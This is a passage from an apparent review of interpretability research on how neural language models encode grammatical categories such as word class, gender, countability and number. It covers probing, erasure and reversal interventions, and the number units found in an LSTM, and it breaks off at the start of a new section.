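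Kim and Smolensky point out that BERT could pass this test either by having an abstract category of nouns or by placing the new word next to one familiar noun and treating the two alike. They propose checking whether a whole region of the vector space works equally well, or only a single point. In a follow-up, *Abstraction via exemplars?*, Misra and Kim (2023) argue that the two explanations are compatible, because an abstract category may arise from stored examples. Similarly, Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) found that large models that had learned an invented noun as the object of an active verb like "spray" also accepted it as the subject of the passive. The models did this by using how their word vectors are organised by meaning.

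Language models can learn to distinguish nouns from verbs from little text. Qin, Wang and Lake (2024), in *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input*, trained small LSTMs and transformers on speech addressed to a single child, using separate datasets of 212,000 to 240,000 words for three children. Given blanks such as "we are going to [blank] here", the models identified whether a noun or a verb was missing 94% to 98% of the time. Always answering "verb" would have scored 61% to 65%. The same models did poorly on subject-verb agreement and were close to chance when a relative clause came between subject and verb. A model can therefore be good at identifying nouns and still be unable to use their number.

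Word class also appears early in training. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, compared the hidden states of an LSTM language model with those of networks trained to predict either the next word's part of speech or the topic of the article. The language model's hidden states came to resemble those of the part-of-speech network first. Probe scores barely changed while the language model improved, which Saphra and Lopez think may be due to memorisation.

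A model may learn a word class as a whole or one word at a time. Linguists disagree about whether children begin with abstract categories or store individual examples and generalise later. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for both patterns in GPT-2 small at 450 points during training. They used classes of verbs, such as one containing "give" and "sell" and another containing "go" and "walk". The next word is likely to be a recipient after "gave something to the" and a place after "went to the". For each pair of verbs, they measured how much the model's next-word predictions differed.

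The two verb classes separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. For two other verb classes, both changes began at the same time. Verbs in the same class then kept diverging until the end of training. The 50-step lead is small, and it may reflect how Jian and Manning measured the changes. They used a statistical test to detect differences between classes but a rise in the average to detect differences within them, and the test may have been more sensitive. Their comparison with plain word counts makes this less likely, because in those counts individual verbs diverged first and the classes emerged later. The study did not include noun classes.

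### Gender and German plurals

Gender is easier to test than most categories because other words have to match it. Hahn and Baroni took Italian phrases like *il congeniale candidato* ("the congenial candidate") and compared each phrase's probability with the masculine article *il* and with the feminine *la*. The adjective has the same form in both genders. Their letter-by-letter LSTM gave the version with the right article a higher probability in 93.1% of cases, even though none of the adjective-noun combinations occurred in its training text. But Italian nouns ending in *-o* are usually masculine and those ending in *-a* are usually feminine, so the LSTM could have matched the article to the noun's last vowel.

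German nouns are a stricter test because their form is a much less reliable guide to gender. *Der sehr rote Baum* ("the very red tree") needs *der* because *Baum* is masculine, and nothing else in the phrase shows the gender. A method that chose the article by counting word sequences fell to chance (one in three) once an adjective came between the article and the noun, but the LSTM could still find the right article.

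Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, looked for the units that carry gender in eight French LSTMs. In sentences such as *la robe avec le sac est bleue* ("the dress with the bag is blue"), the adjective has to match the feminine *robe* and not the masculine *sac*. They set one unit at a time to zero and found that each LSTM had between one and five units with a large effect on agreement. Zeroing one of these units could lower accuracy by more than 40% in some constructions where a noun of the other gender came between the two words that had to agree.

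The damage was much greater for feminine nouns than for masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues take this as support for masculine being the default, which the LSTM uses unless it has stored "feminine". But a network that had lost all information about gender, and always chose the masculine adjective, would also get every masculine noun right. A default would produce this asymmetry, but masculine nouns could still have their own signal, spread over many units.

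German forms plurals in several ways: *Auto* becomes *Autos*, *Lied* ("song") becomes *Lieder*, and *Apfel* ("apple") becomes *Äpfel*. A number probe might learn a few endings and miss what plurals have in common. To test this, Hahn and Baroni trained a probe on plurals in *-n*, *-s* and *-e* and tested it on the other types. On their letter-by-letter LSTM, the probe was 78.8% accurate for nouns like *Lieder* but only 60.8% for nouns like *Äpfel*, which change just a vowel. Probes on the spelling-only network were close to 50% on both. Probes on an LSTM that read whole words reached 90.7% and 97.5% for words in its vocabulary. Number was thus largely independent of the ending in the word-based model, but only partly so in the letter-based one.

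A network may also have to represent which plural class a noun belongs to. In *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes*, Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues (2021) trained LSTMs, which were not language models, to turn singular nouns into plurals. The LSTMs received a noun's letters and gender, and produced the right final letter for 92.3% of new nouns. When the researchers falsely labelled nouns as feminine, most of the predicted plurals changed to end in *-n* or *-en*, the usual feminine endings.

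The LSTMs had also learned to use a noun's length as a shortcut, since nouns with plurals in *-s* tend to be short. When Dankers and colleagues lengthened such nouns by putting another word in front, as in German compounds, the LSTMs produced *-s* less often. The extra word should have made no difference, because the second part of a German compound generally determines its plural. Probes that predicted the plural type from the hidden states did no better than a simple rule based on gender and the last two letters, and they did clearly worse for plurals in *-er*.

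### Countability and animacy

A researcher can test countability, the difference between "chair" and "furniture", with the words that precede a noun. "We don't need a chair" is fine, and so is "we don't need much furniture", but exchanging the nouns makes both sentences wrong. All the nouns are singular, so number cannot help. It isn't enough to check that "chair" is more probable than "furniture" after "a", because "chair" might be more probable everywhere. The solution is to compare the preference in the two contexts:

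score = log [P(chair | a) / P(furniture | a)] − log [P(chair | much) / P(furniture | much)]

Here "a" and "much" stand for the openings "we don't need a" and "we don't need much". Suppose a model gives "chair" a probability of 0.004 after "a" and 0.0001 after "much", and gives "furniture" 0.0002 after "a" and 0.001 after "much". The ratio of "chair" to "furniture" is 20 after "a" and 0.1 after "much", so the score is log 20 − log 0.1 = log 200, or about 5.3. If "chair" were ten times as probable in both contexts, both ratios would be ten times as large and the score would stay the same. If countability had no effect on the model's probabilities, the score would be zero.

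"A furniture" can be the beginning of "a furniture shop", where "a" belongs to "shop", so the researcher should score each noun together with the full stop after it. Nouns like "cake", which can be count or mass, let a probe be tested on the same word in both groups. The neighbouring words still differ, as in "a cake" and "some cake", so the probe may detect only the "a".

A researcher can test for animacy by checking whether the model chooses correctly between "who" and "which". Comparing vectors gives less direct evidence, as in the study of names and categories by Gupta and colleagues. When they sorted their vectors into four groups by similarity alone, two groups contained most of the people, and the other two most of the places and natural objects. The difference between names and categories became visible only with more groups. But people and rivers appear in different contexts in news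 reports, so the groups may reflect topics rather than animacy. Some of the finer groups clearly did, with composers in one and astronomers in another.

### Designing a fair test for proper nouns

A probe can seem to detect proper nouns when it is relying on other cues. The most obvious is the capital letter, which a probe can learn to recognise because many models have separate vocabulary entries for "Rose" and "rose". Rare names also tend to split into more tokens than common nouns, and a probe may detect the last piece of a long word. Names and common nouns may differ in frequency, and the noun's vector may encode whether "the" came before it.

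A fair test starts with words that can be either proper or common nouns, such as "baker", "rose" and "grace". In lower case, the surname "baker" and the occupation have the same spelling and tokens, and the word's overall frequency can't show which one is meant. But a model that has rarely seen names in lower case may do badly for that reason alone, so it is worth reporting results with and without capitals.

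The article needs more work. "The baker" and "baker" differ in exactly the cue that the probe should not rely on, so the test set should contain all four combinations:

| | With "the" | Without an article |
|---|---|---|
| Proper noun | the Thames | Paris |
| Common noun | the river | water |

A probe that only detects "the" will correctly classify "Paris" as a name and "the river" as a common noun, but it will misclassify "the Thames" and "water". Its average accuracy would still be high on ordinary text, where the last two cases are less typical, so accuracy has to be reported separately for each of the four cases. All the nouns should be singular, because most names are. Names of people should be paired with nouns for people, and names of places with nouns for places, or the probe may detect animacy instead.

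All examples of a word, in both its uses, should then go into either the training set or the test set. The probe also needs to be compared with baselines that use only the possible confounds: the previous word, the number of tokens, the frequency and the spelling. A network trained only to copy words, like the one Hahn and Baroni used, is a good baseline for spelling. These comparisons are necessary even if the probe has high selectivity.

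Even a probe that beats all its rivals shows only that the information is there. To test whether the model can act on it, a researcher can adapt the method of Kim and Smolensky and teach a masked-word model two invented words in sentences of equal length:

We met with blick.

We met the dax.

A test might teach a model "blick" as a name and "dax" as a common noun. If the model then preferred "dax" after "the", that would prove little, because it would only be repeating what it had seen. Better test sentences are "every [blank] was asleep", which needs "dax", and "my friend [blank] was asleep", which needs "blick", because neither contains the words that surrounded the new nouns in training. The second sentence also helps check that the model hasn't mistaken "blick" for a mass noun, like "resistance" in "we met with resistance". A model that had made this mistake should not accept "blick"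 after "my friend".

As with minimal pairs for number, the model has to get both sentences right. The test also needs many pairs of training sentences, with the new words swapping roles, because the model might pass on a single pair only because a new word's starting vector happened to favour the right answer. If the model passes with names of people but not with names of places, it may have learned how to talk about people without having a general category of proper nouns.

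## Removing or reversing number to see whether the model uses it

If a model relies on an encoding of number, changing that encoding should change the verbs it predicts. Giulianelli and colleagues showed this on a small scale when they corrected an LSTM's encoding of the subject's number. Most later experiments make larger changes. If a researcher removes number completely, the model can no longer tell whether "is" or "are" is correct, so its accuracy should fall to about 50% on a balanced test. Reversing number should make the model prefer "are" after "the key to the cabinets", and its accuracy should approach zero.

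Reversing number is a more demanding test than removing it. Almost any serious damage to a model could lower its accuracy to 50%, but damage alone is unlikely to make it choose the wrong verb nearly every time.

### The arithmetic of removal and reversal

Both changes start from a linear probe whose weights w have been scaled to length one. The sum w·r then measures how far a hidden state r lies along the probe's direction, and removal subtracts that part:

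r' = r − (w·r)w

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and r = (2, 1), as in the earlier example, w·r is 2, so

r' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The weighted sum is now 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, and the probe gives singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each. Subtracting twice as much moves the vector to its mirror image on the plural side:

r' = (2, 1) − 2 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, −2.2)

The sum is now −2 instead of 2, and the probability of singular is 0.12 instead of 0.88. Neither change affects the part of the vector at right angles to w.

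Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a hidden state has hundreds of entries and a new probe trained on the altered vectors can often find number along another direction. Researchers then remove that direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. This method is called iterative null-space projection (a probe's null space is the set of vectors for which its weighted sum is zero). Each round removes one dimension, along with any other information it held. In the example with two entries, a second round would leave only (0, 0), erasing everything else the vector contained.

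Elazar and colleagues used this procedure in 2021 for a method called amnesic probing. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) describe its steps in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The researcher checks that a probe can read the property, erases the property, and measures how much worse the model performs. Removing the same number of random directions should reduce performance less, and giving the correct labels back to the model should restore most of its performance.

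### Separate encodings for nouns and verbs

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, applied amnesic probing to BERT, using the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected. They trained linear probes on nouns, on visible verbs, on the masked position where BERT has to supply the verb, and on a mixture of nouns and verbs. The probes identified nouns and visible verbs as singular or plural almost perfectly at every layer. At the masked position, information about number was absent at the input and built up over the first seven layers.

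The noun and verb probes learned different directions, roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly at right angles after that. In the lowest layer, a probe trained on verbs systematically gave the wrong number for nouns. English spelling may explain the opposition, since a final "-s" usually marks a plural noun but a singular verb. Lasri and colleagues point out that some singular nouns, such as "hit", are also plural verbs.

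They then erased number from either the subject or the masked verb, in one layer at a time. The table shows how many percentage points of agreement accuracy BERT lost, and how many it lost when they removed as many random directions instead.

| Layer | Subject, number erased | Subject, random | Masked verb, number erased | Masked verb, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 32 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
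| 2 | 27 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 1 |

A drop in accuracy of about 30 points is close to the largest that losing information about number could cause, because BERT gets nearly all of these sentences right and a model that always predicted the singular would still get about 68% of them right.

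The table also shows when information about number moves from the subject to other words. Erasing it from the subject hurts performance only up to layer 8, so by then the information has reached other words. Erasing it from the masked verb hurts performance only from layer 9, because before that BERT can still get it from other words. The losses at the subject shrink gradually, which suggests that the transfer takes several layers, though Lasri and colleagues concede they cannot say exactly which.

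To test whether nouns and verbs share an encoding, they swapped the projectors, which are the sets of removals learned for each kind of word. Applying the verb projectors at the subject did no harm, nor did applying the noun projector at the masked verb, so BERT relies on separate encodings for nouns and verbs. The swap also suggests that the original losses were not just general damage, since removing dozens of directions learned from the other kind of word had little effect.

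The mixed probe's accuracy was misleading. It could read number perfectly from nouns, verbs and masked verbs, but its projector had little effect at the masked verb, so the probe was reading number there in a way that BERT did not depend on.

Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention between words. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. Over a range of layers, accuracy fell by only about 10% when they stopped the masked verb from attending to the subject, but by up to about 40% when they stopped every word from doing so. The largest drop came from blocking layers 2 to 8. Most of the information about number therefore seems to reach the verb through other words. But blocking attention is cruder than projection, because it cuts off all information from the subject, including its meaning.

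### Reversing the subject's number in BERT

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, went further and reversed number. They used null-space projection to find up to eight directions, b1 to b8, and changed each hidden state h to

h' = h − α × [(b1·h)b1 + … + (b8·h)b8]

Setting α = 1 removes number, and α = 2 produces the mirror image. The largest effects came with α = 5, well beyond the mirror image. In the two-entry example, α = 5 gives (2, 1) − 5 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−4, −7), which has a weighted sum of −8. The vector is then four times as far on the plural side as it originally was on the singular side.

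The test sentences had a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "the author that the teacher admires is happy". BERT originally chose the right verb in 91.7% of them. After Hao and Linzen reversed number at every word in layer 8, it chose the wrong verb in 84.6%. They got similar results from 25 other copies of BERT, each trained from different random starting weights. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain such consistent errors.

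Reversing only the subject's vector in layer 8 had a much weaker effect, leaving BERT right in 57.5% of sentences, because other words can also show the subject's number. In "the author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular, and reversing its vector in any layer up to the sixth brought accuracy close to zero. In "the author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" shows it too, and reversing the subject's vector had no effect, even when the vector for "admires" was also reversed. Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT spreads number over several positions when more than one word signals it.

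In layers 10 to 12, even reversal at every word had no effect when Hao and Linzen used directions learned from the vectors of subjects. When they learned new directions from the position of the verb, accuracy at layer 12 dropped to 7.6%. This fits Lasri and colleagues' finding that nouns and verbs have separate encodings. It also shows that a researcher who tests a badly chosen direction could easily conclude, wrongly, that the last layers do not use a linear encoding.

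### Which copies of number matter

Klafka and Ettinger had found the subject's number in the vectors of all the words in a sentence. In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023) tested which of these copies BERT uses. They masked the verb in sentences like "this short boy definitely admires the firefighter" and changed one word's vector in one layer at a time. They either reflected the vector across the probe's boundary between singular and plural or replaced it with the vector for the same position in "these short boys definitely admire the firefighter".

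Neither change had any effect at the adjective, the object or the object's article, although probes could read the subject's number there. Replacing the vector of "boy" or "this" in the earlier layers, or of the masked verb in the later ones, made BERT give much more probability to wrong verb forms. Replacing the adverb's vector gave the wrong forms a probability of only about 5%. No probing measure, including description length, distinguished the copies of the subject's number that BERT used from those it didn't.

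Hanna and colleagues conclude that BERT uses the subject's number only where it is stored in the subject or in words that agree with it. This seems to conflict with Lasri and colleagues' finding that information about number passes through other words, but both results can hold if several words carry the same number, since the others can then make up for a change to any one of them. The experiment shows that BERT's choice doesn't depend on the adjective alone, but BERT may still use it.

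### Changing a clause boundary

Researchers can also reverse how a model represents the sentence structure that determines which noun's number matters. In "the skater the officers love [blank] happy", the blank is outside the relative clause and needs "is". If BERT treated the blank as inside the clause, "officers" would be the subject and "are" would be more likely. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*.

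They found eight directions that separated words inside relative clauses from words outside them. All the verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, so that the directions would not pick up number. Their method, AlterRep, resembles a mirror image, except that the researcher picks the side. To mark a word as inside a clause, it makes the word's position positive along all eight directions, flipping only those that were negative, and then multiplies the result by a constant. They measured the effect with

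error = P(wrong verb) / [P(wrong verb) + P(right verb)]

where the two verbs were "is" and "are".

Marking the blank as inside the clause raised the error by up to 14 percentage points, in layer 7. Marking it as outside lowered the error by 2 points at most, but the error was only about 8% to begin with. Among sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the reduction reached 16 points. The changes had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause, as English grammar predicts. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly.

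Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer, but changing it had the expected effect only in the middle ones. Even there, the 14-point effect was much smaller than the near-complete reversals that Hao and Linzen achieved with number. BERT may have other ways to find the subject, or the eight directions may capture only part of how it represents the boundary. Ravfogel and colleagues advise caution about negative results because the later layers are not linear and may transform an altered vector in ways that a linear method does not account for.

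### A single axis in larger models

BERT is small and predicts masked words. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, reversed number in six next-word models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. For openings such as "the key to the cabinets", the model's preference for a plural verb was

preference = score(are) + score(were) − score(is) − score(was)

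Schiffman found directions without training a probe, by looking for those along which hidden states vary between openings and that also affect the preference. A direction must vary to distinguish singular from plural subjects, and it must affect the preference to influence the verb. In every model, the strongest direction had at least 40 times the strength of the next.

The table shows the results on 600 new openings when Schiffman kept only this axis, removed it or reversed it. Each figure is the probability that the model prefers the plural more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one. Perfect agreement would score 1, guessing 0.5 and complete reversal 0.

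| Model | Unchanged | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Removing number pushed the models' agreement accuracy below chance. The openings all contained an attractor, so the models probably matched the verb to the attractor once they had lost the subject's number. Keeping only the axis improved agreement over the unchanged models, perhaps because this discarded the attractor's influence.

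The axis was always in the last part of the network, and in GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2 it was in the last layer. By then the model's prediction of the next word is largely fixed, so the axis may represent "a plural verb comes next" rather than "the subject is plural". It would still encode number, but we would learn little from it about how the model found the subject.

Schiffman also reversed the axis while the models wrote longer texts. GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal, that they is endowed". The procedure intervened only when one of the four forms of "be" was reasonably likely, with just enough strength to flip the preference, so this error is expected. Llama's "artificial intelligence have already made great strides" is more interesting, because Schiffman did not use "have" to find the axis.

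### Damage and incomplete removal

A drop in accuracy is only evidence that the model uses number if the change left other information intact. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that iterative null-space projection can destroy much of this other information. They erased word classes and grammatical links from BERT and measured how well it could still predict words that it was allowed to see. Before erasure, its accuracy was 94.1%. Erasing 45 fine-grained word classes took 765 projections, in a space of only 768 dimensions, and reduced accuracy to 14.6%, but 765 random projections reduced it to 4.9%. Random projections also reduced accuracy more than targeted ones for grammatical links, though not for a coarser set of 12 word classes.

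Two newer methods gave much clearer results. Mean projection removes the difference between the average vector of a class and the average of the other classes, so it needs only one direction per class. LEACE computes a change that provably removes everything a linear classifier could use. Accuracy was 65.4% after mean projection with 45 directions, compared with 93.9% after removing 45 random directions. For LEACE, the figures were 71.0% and 94.0%. Adding the correct word classes back raised accuracy to about 97% for both methods and to 92% for null-space projection. Because 97% is higher than the original accuracy, the added classes may have given BERT information it didn't have before, so the recovery is weaker evidence than the comparison with random directions.

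Number has only two values, so removing it is less destructive. Lasri and colleagues had to remove at most 70 directions, and removing as many random directions did almost no harm beyond the input layer. As a different control, Hao and Linzen applied their reversal to words other than nouns and verbs. This had no effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts words, while changes along eight random directions made perplexity 52.8 times as high. But words other than nouns and verbs may have almost no component along the number directions, in which case even five times that component would be a small change. The control would then be poor evidence about damage to nouns and verbs.

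Experiments without a random control are hard to interpret. Ozaki and colleagues used the same reversal on a Hindi LSTM to add or remove the marker *-ne* on subjects. A Hindi verb agrees with its subject if the subject is unmarked, and with its object if the subject is marked but the object is not. Adding the marker made the LSTM switch from subject agreement to object agreement, but removing it only brought agreement close to chance. They acknowledge that they did not test random directions, so general damage may explain some of the effect.

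Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured damage and incompleteness directly, using agreement in BERT. They trained two extra probes on separate sentences, one to predict the subject's number from the masked verb's vector and the other to predict the number of an intervening noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". After a change to the subject's number, the first probe should predict the intended number and the second probe's prediction should stay the same.

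For a reversal, completeness is the probability that the first probe gives to the new number. For a removal, the probe should give both numbers 0.5, and completeness is

1 − 2 × |P(singular) − 0.5|

so a probe that still gave singular a probability of 0.9 would mean a completeness of 0.2. Preservation measures how little the second probe's answer moves. (Canby and colleagues call it "selectivity", but it is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The table shows the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

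| Method | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal with AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Reversal with a non-linear probe (best of three) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Removal by null-space projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Removal with RLACE, a more recent method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and null-space projection used the same classifiers, so the choice of directions cannot explain the large difference between them. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is removal itself. Reversing the number of "boy" should produce something like the vector for "boys", but no English sentence has a subject without number. A probe that was never trained on such a vector may confidently classify it as singular or plural even if the number is gone, so the low completeness may partly reflect a fault in the measurement. The rest of BERT was never trained on such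 vectors either, which is a good reason to prefer reversal.

AlterRep also had the greatest effect on BERT's verbs. Accuracy was 98.6% before the change and fell to nearly zero at most settings. In layers 1 to 9, reversals with a non-linear probe were more reliable, so no single method is best in every layer.

### Backup routes

Removing number from one place may have no effect because the model can get it from another. In Lasri and colleagues' experiment, BERT could restore number to the masked verb's vector after it was erased in an early layer. In Hao and Linzen's, reversing number at "author" had no effect when the sentence also contained "admires". The control is to change several positions or layers together, as Hao and Linzen did when they reversed number at every word.

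In another of Schiffman's experiments, removal and reversal gave different results. After "when Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". Reversing a small set of directions at the last word made all six models prefer the wrong name, but removing those directions left scores between 0.80 and 1. The scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.69 only when Schiffman also removed directions at the second "John". Removal at the last word alone would have suggested that the directions there hardly mattered. Reversal showed that they could control the answer, but could not rule out that the model had another source for it.

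### Effects through unused paths

A change can also flip the verb through a part of the hidden state that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose that entry E is +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but no later component reads it. Entry F strongly affects the verb but is zero in every ordinary sentence. A singular subject then gives (1, 0) and a plural one (−1, 0). The direction w = (0.71, 0.71) separates the two perfectly, and reversing the singular vector along it gives approximately

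(1, 0) − 2 × 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, −1)

F is now −1, and the verb changes. The intervention has activated a path that no real sentence would, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model reads number from this direction. Schiffman cites a 2024 paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda on this kind of illusion.

Replacing the whole vector with the one from the matching plural sentence, (−1, 0), exposes the mistake, because F stays at zero and the verb does not change. Hanna and colleagues compared reflection with this kind of replacement. At the masked verb and at "this", reflection had the same effects as replacement but weaker, as expected if both acted on the same encoding. At the subject, replacement had a large effect and reflection almost none. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the probe had found a different encoding from the one BERT uses, or that reflection works badly on nouns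 split into several tokens. Reflecting along a single direction may also not have been enough, since Lasri and colleagues had to remove at least 17 directions to erase number from nouns.

The danger is greatest when researchers train a direction specifically to change the verb. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, did this in four models with between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters. Given a vector r from "the man near the cabinet" and a vector s from "the men near the cabinet", their method computes

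r' = r + (a·s − a·r)a

This gives r the same position along direction a as s, without changing the rest of r. Because the new position comes from a real sentence, it is never as extreme as one produced with α = 5. But training selects a for its effect on the verb, so a could include something like F.

Boguraev and colleagues tested their directions on new sentence pairs and added two controls. One kept the openings but replaced the verbs with unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run", so number should not affect the choice between them. The other applied the number directions to different constructions, including the choice between "he" and "she" in sentences like "Mary lied because she". The directions affected agreement much more than either control, even in languages other than the one used for training. They also worked with number-marked words that were not in the training data. The directions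 are therefore unlikely to work only for a few training words or to disrupt predictions in general. These results don't rule out an unused path, though, because a direction that acted through F would also change only number-marked words. To rule one out, a researcher would still have to compare each change with a replacement of the whole vector.

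## Finding the units, neurons and attention heads that carry number

A direction in a hidden state shows that a model uses number at a certain word and layer, but not which parts of the network put it there or pass it on to the verb. To find those parts, researchers intervene on individual components, such as LSTM units or transformer attention heads, mainly by ablation or activation patching.

### Ablation and patching

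Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model loses. The simplest way is to set the component's activity to zero, but zero isn't always neutral. Suppose a neuron's activity is 2.6 after singular subjects and 2.4 after plural ones, and later layers only work properly when it is near 2.5. Setting it to zero could disturb many predictions, including the verb, even if the difference between 2.6 and 2.4 has no effect. Mean ablation sets the activity to its average over many sentences, here 2.5, so it removes only the difference between singular and plural. Resample ablation uses the component's activity on another sentence, so the value is always one that really occurs.

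The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected neurons seemed to hold information about capitals. But the lead hardly changed when Yavuz instead gave them the values they had on other questions. The comparison with random neurons did not reveal that the selected neurons' activity is nearly the same on every question and therefore can't distinguish Paris from Stockholm.

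Activation patching replaces a component's activity with the activity it has on another input, usually the other half of a minimal pair. The researcher runs the model on "the key to the cabinets" and stores the activity of every component. The model then processes "the keys to the cabinets", but with one component set to its stored value. If d is the score of "is" minus the score of "are", the component's effect is

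recovery = [d(patched) − d(plural)] / [d(singular) − d(plural)]

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for attention heads. If d is 4 for the singular opening and −4 for the plural one, and patching a head raises the plural opening's d to −2, that head has recovered (−2 + 4) / 8 = 25% of the difference. Ablation tests whether the model needs a component, while patching tests whether the component can change the predicted verb when the input words stay the same.

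### Two number units in an LSTM

Lakretz and colleagues used ablation to find out how the LSTM from Gulordava's group carries number from subject to verb. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured the effect on accuracy. A unit is one entry of the hidden state together with its memory cell and gates. Two units in the second layer had the largest effects. The table shows the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

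| Sentence | Full LSTM | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
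| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |

The plural unit matters only for plural subjects and the singular unit only for singular ones. Both matter most when an attractor comes between the subject and the verb. Removing the plural unit also lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3% on the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected. Removing the singular unit had no comparable effect there, so a researcher who used only natural text might have missed the singular unit. The main findings also held for LSTMs trained with other starting weights and settings.

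### How the gates protect the subject's number

A number unit has to store the subject's number, keep it while other nouns go by, and release it when the verb is due. The gates make this possible through the update rule given earlier and a second rule for the output:

new cell = forget gate × old cell + input gate × new content

output = output gate × tanh(new cell)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The singular unit stores a singular subject as a negative value. The next table tracks the unit's value through "the boy near the cars", using invented numbers that fit the behaviour Lakretz and colleagues describe.

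| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | New content | Cell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −1.14 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.14 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.14 |

At "boy", a forget gate of 0 clears the cell and an input gate of 1 lets the new value in. At "cars", the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the cell keeps its value and the plural content of 0.9 never enters it. The output gate now opens and the unit outputs tanh(−1.14) = −0.81. The unit has negative weights to singular verb forms and positive weights to plural ones, so this output raises the score of "greets" and lowers that of "greet". If the gates at "cars" had been the same as at "boy", the cell would have held 0.9 and the unit would have raised the score of "greet" instead.

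Lakretz and colleagues plotted the real gates and found that both number units followed this scheme, except that the plural unit stores plural subjects. In both units, the input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject, as at "near" in the table. The researchers speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "the car doors", where the second noun determines the number of the subject.

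Lakretz and colleagues suspected that units tracking sentence structure hold the gates in position until the verb arrives. To find them, they trained a linear model to predict from the units' activity how many phrases are open at each word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count climbs to six at "teachers" and drops to two at "are". They chose sentences in which the count did not simply follow word position, and the linear model still explained 85% of its variation. A few units contributed far more than the rest. The activity of one, which they call the syntax unit, rises between the subject and its verb and drops abruptly afterwards, even when two relative clauses intervene.

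The syntax unit has unusually strong connections to the gates of both number units. While it is active, it pushes their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, the settings that preserved −1.14 in the example. When its activity turns negative after the verb, it pushes the gates the other way, so the number units can store the number of a new subject.

Lakretz and colleagues conclude that superficial shortcuts can't fully explain agreement in this LSTM, and a unit that tracks the subject-verb link across whole clauses is good evidence for that. The evidence that this unit controls the gates is weaker. Removing all the syntax units together lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun, though the drop was only marginally significant in one condition. When units were removed one at a time, only removing either of the two number units consistently lowered accuracy to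 about chance on the hard sentences. Other units may therefore also help to set the gates.

### Units that follow the last noun

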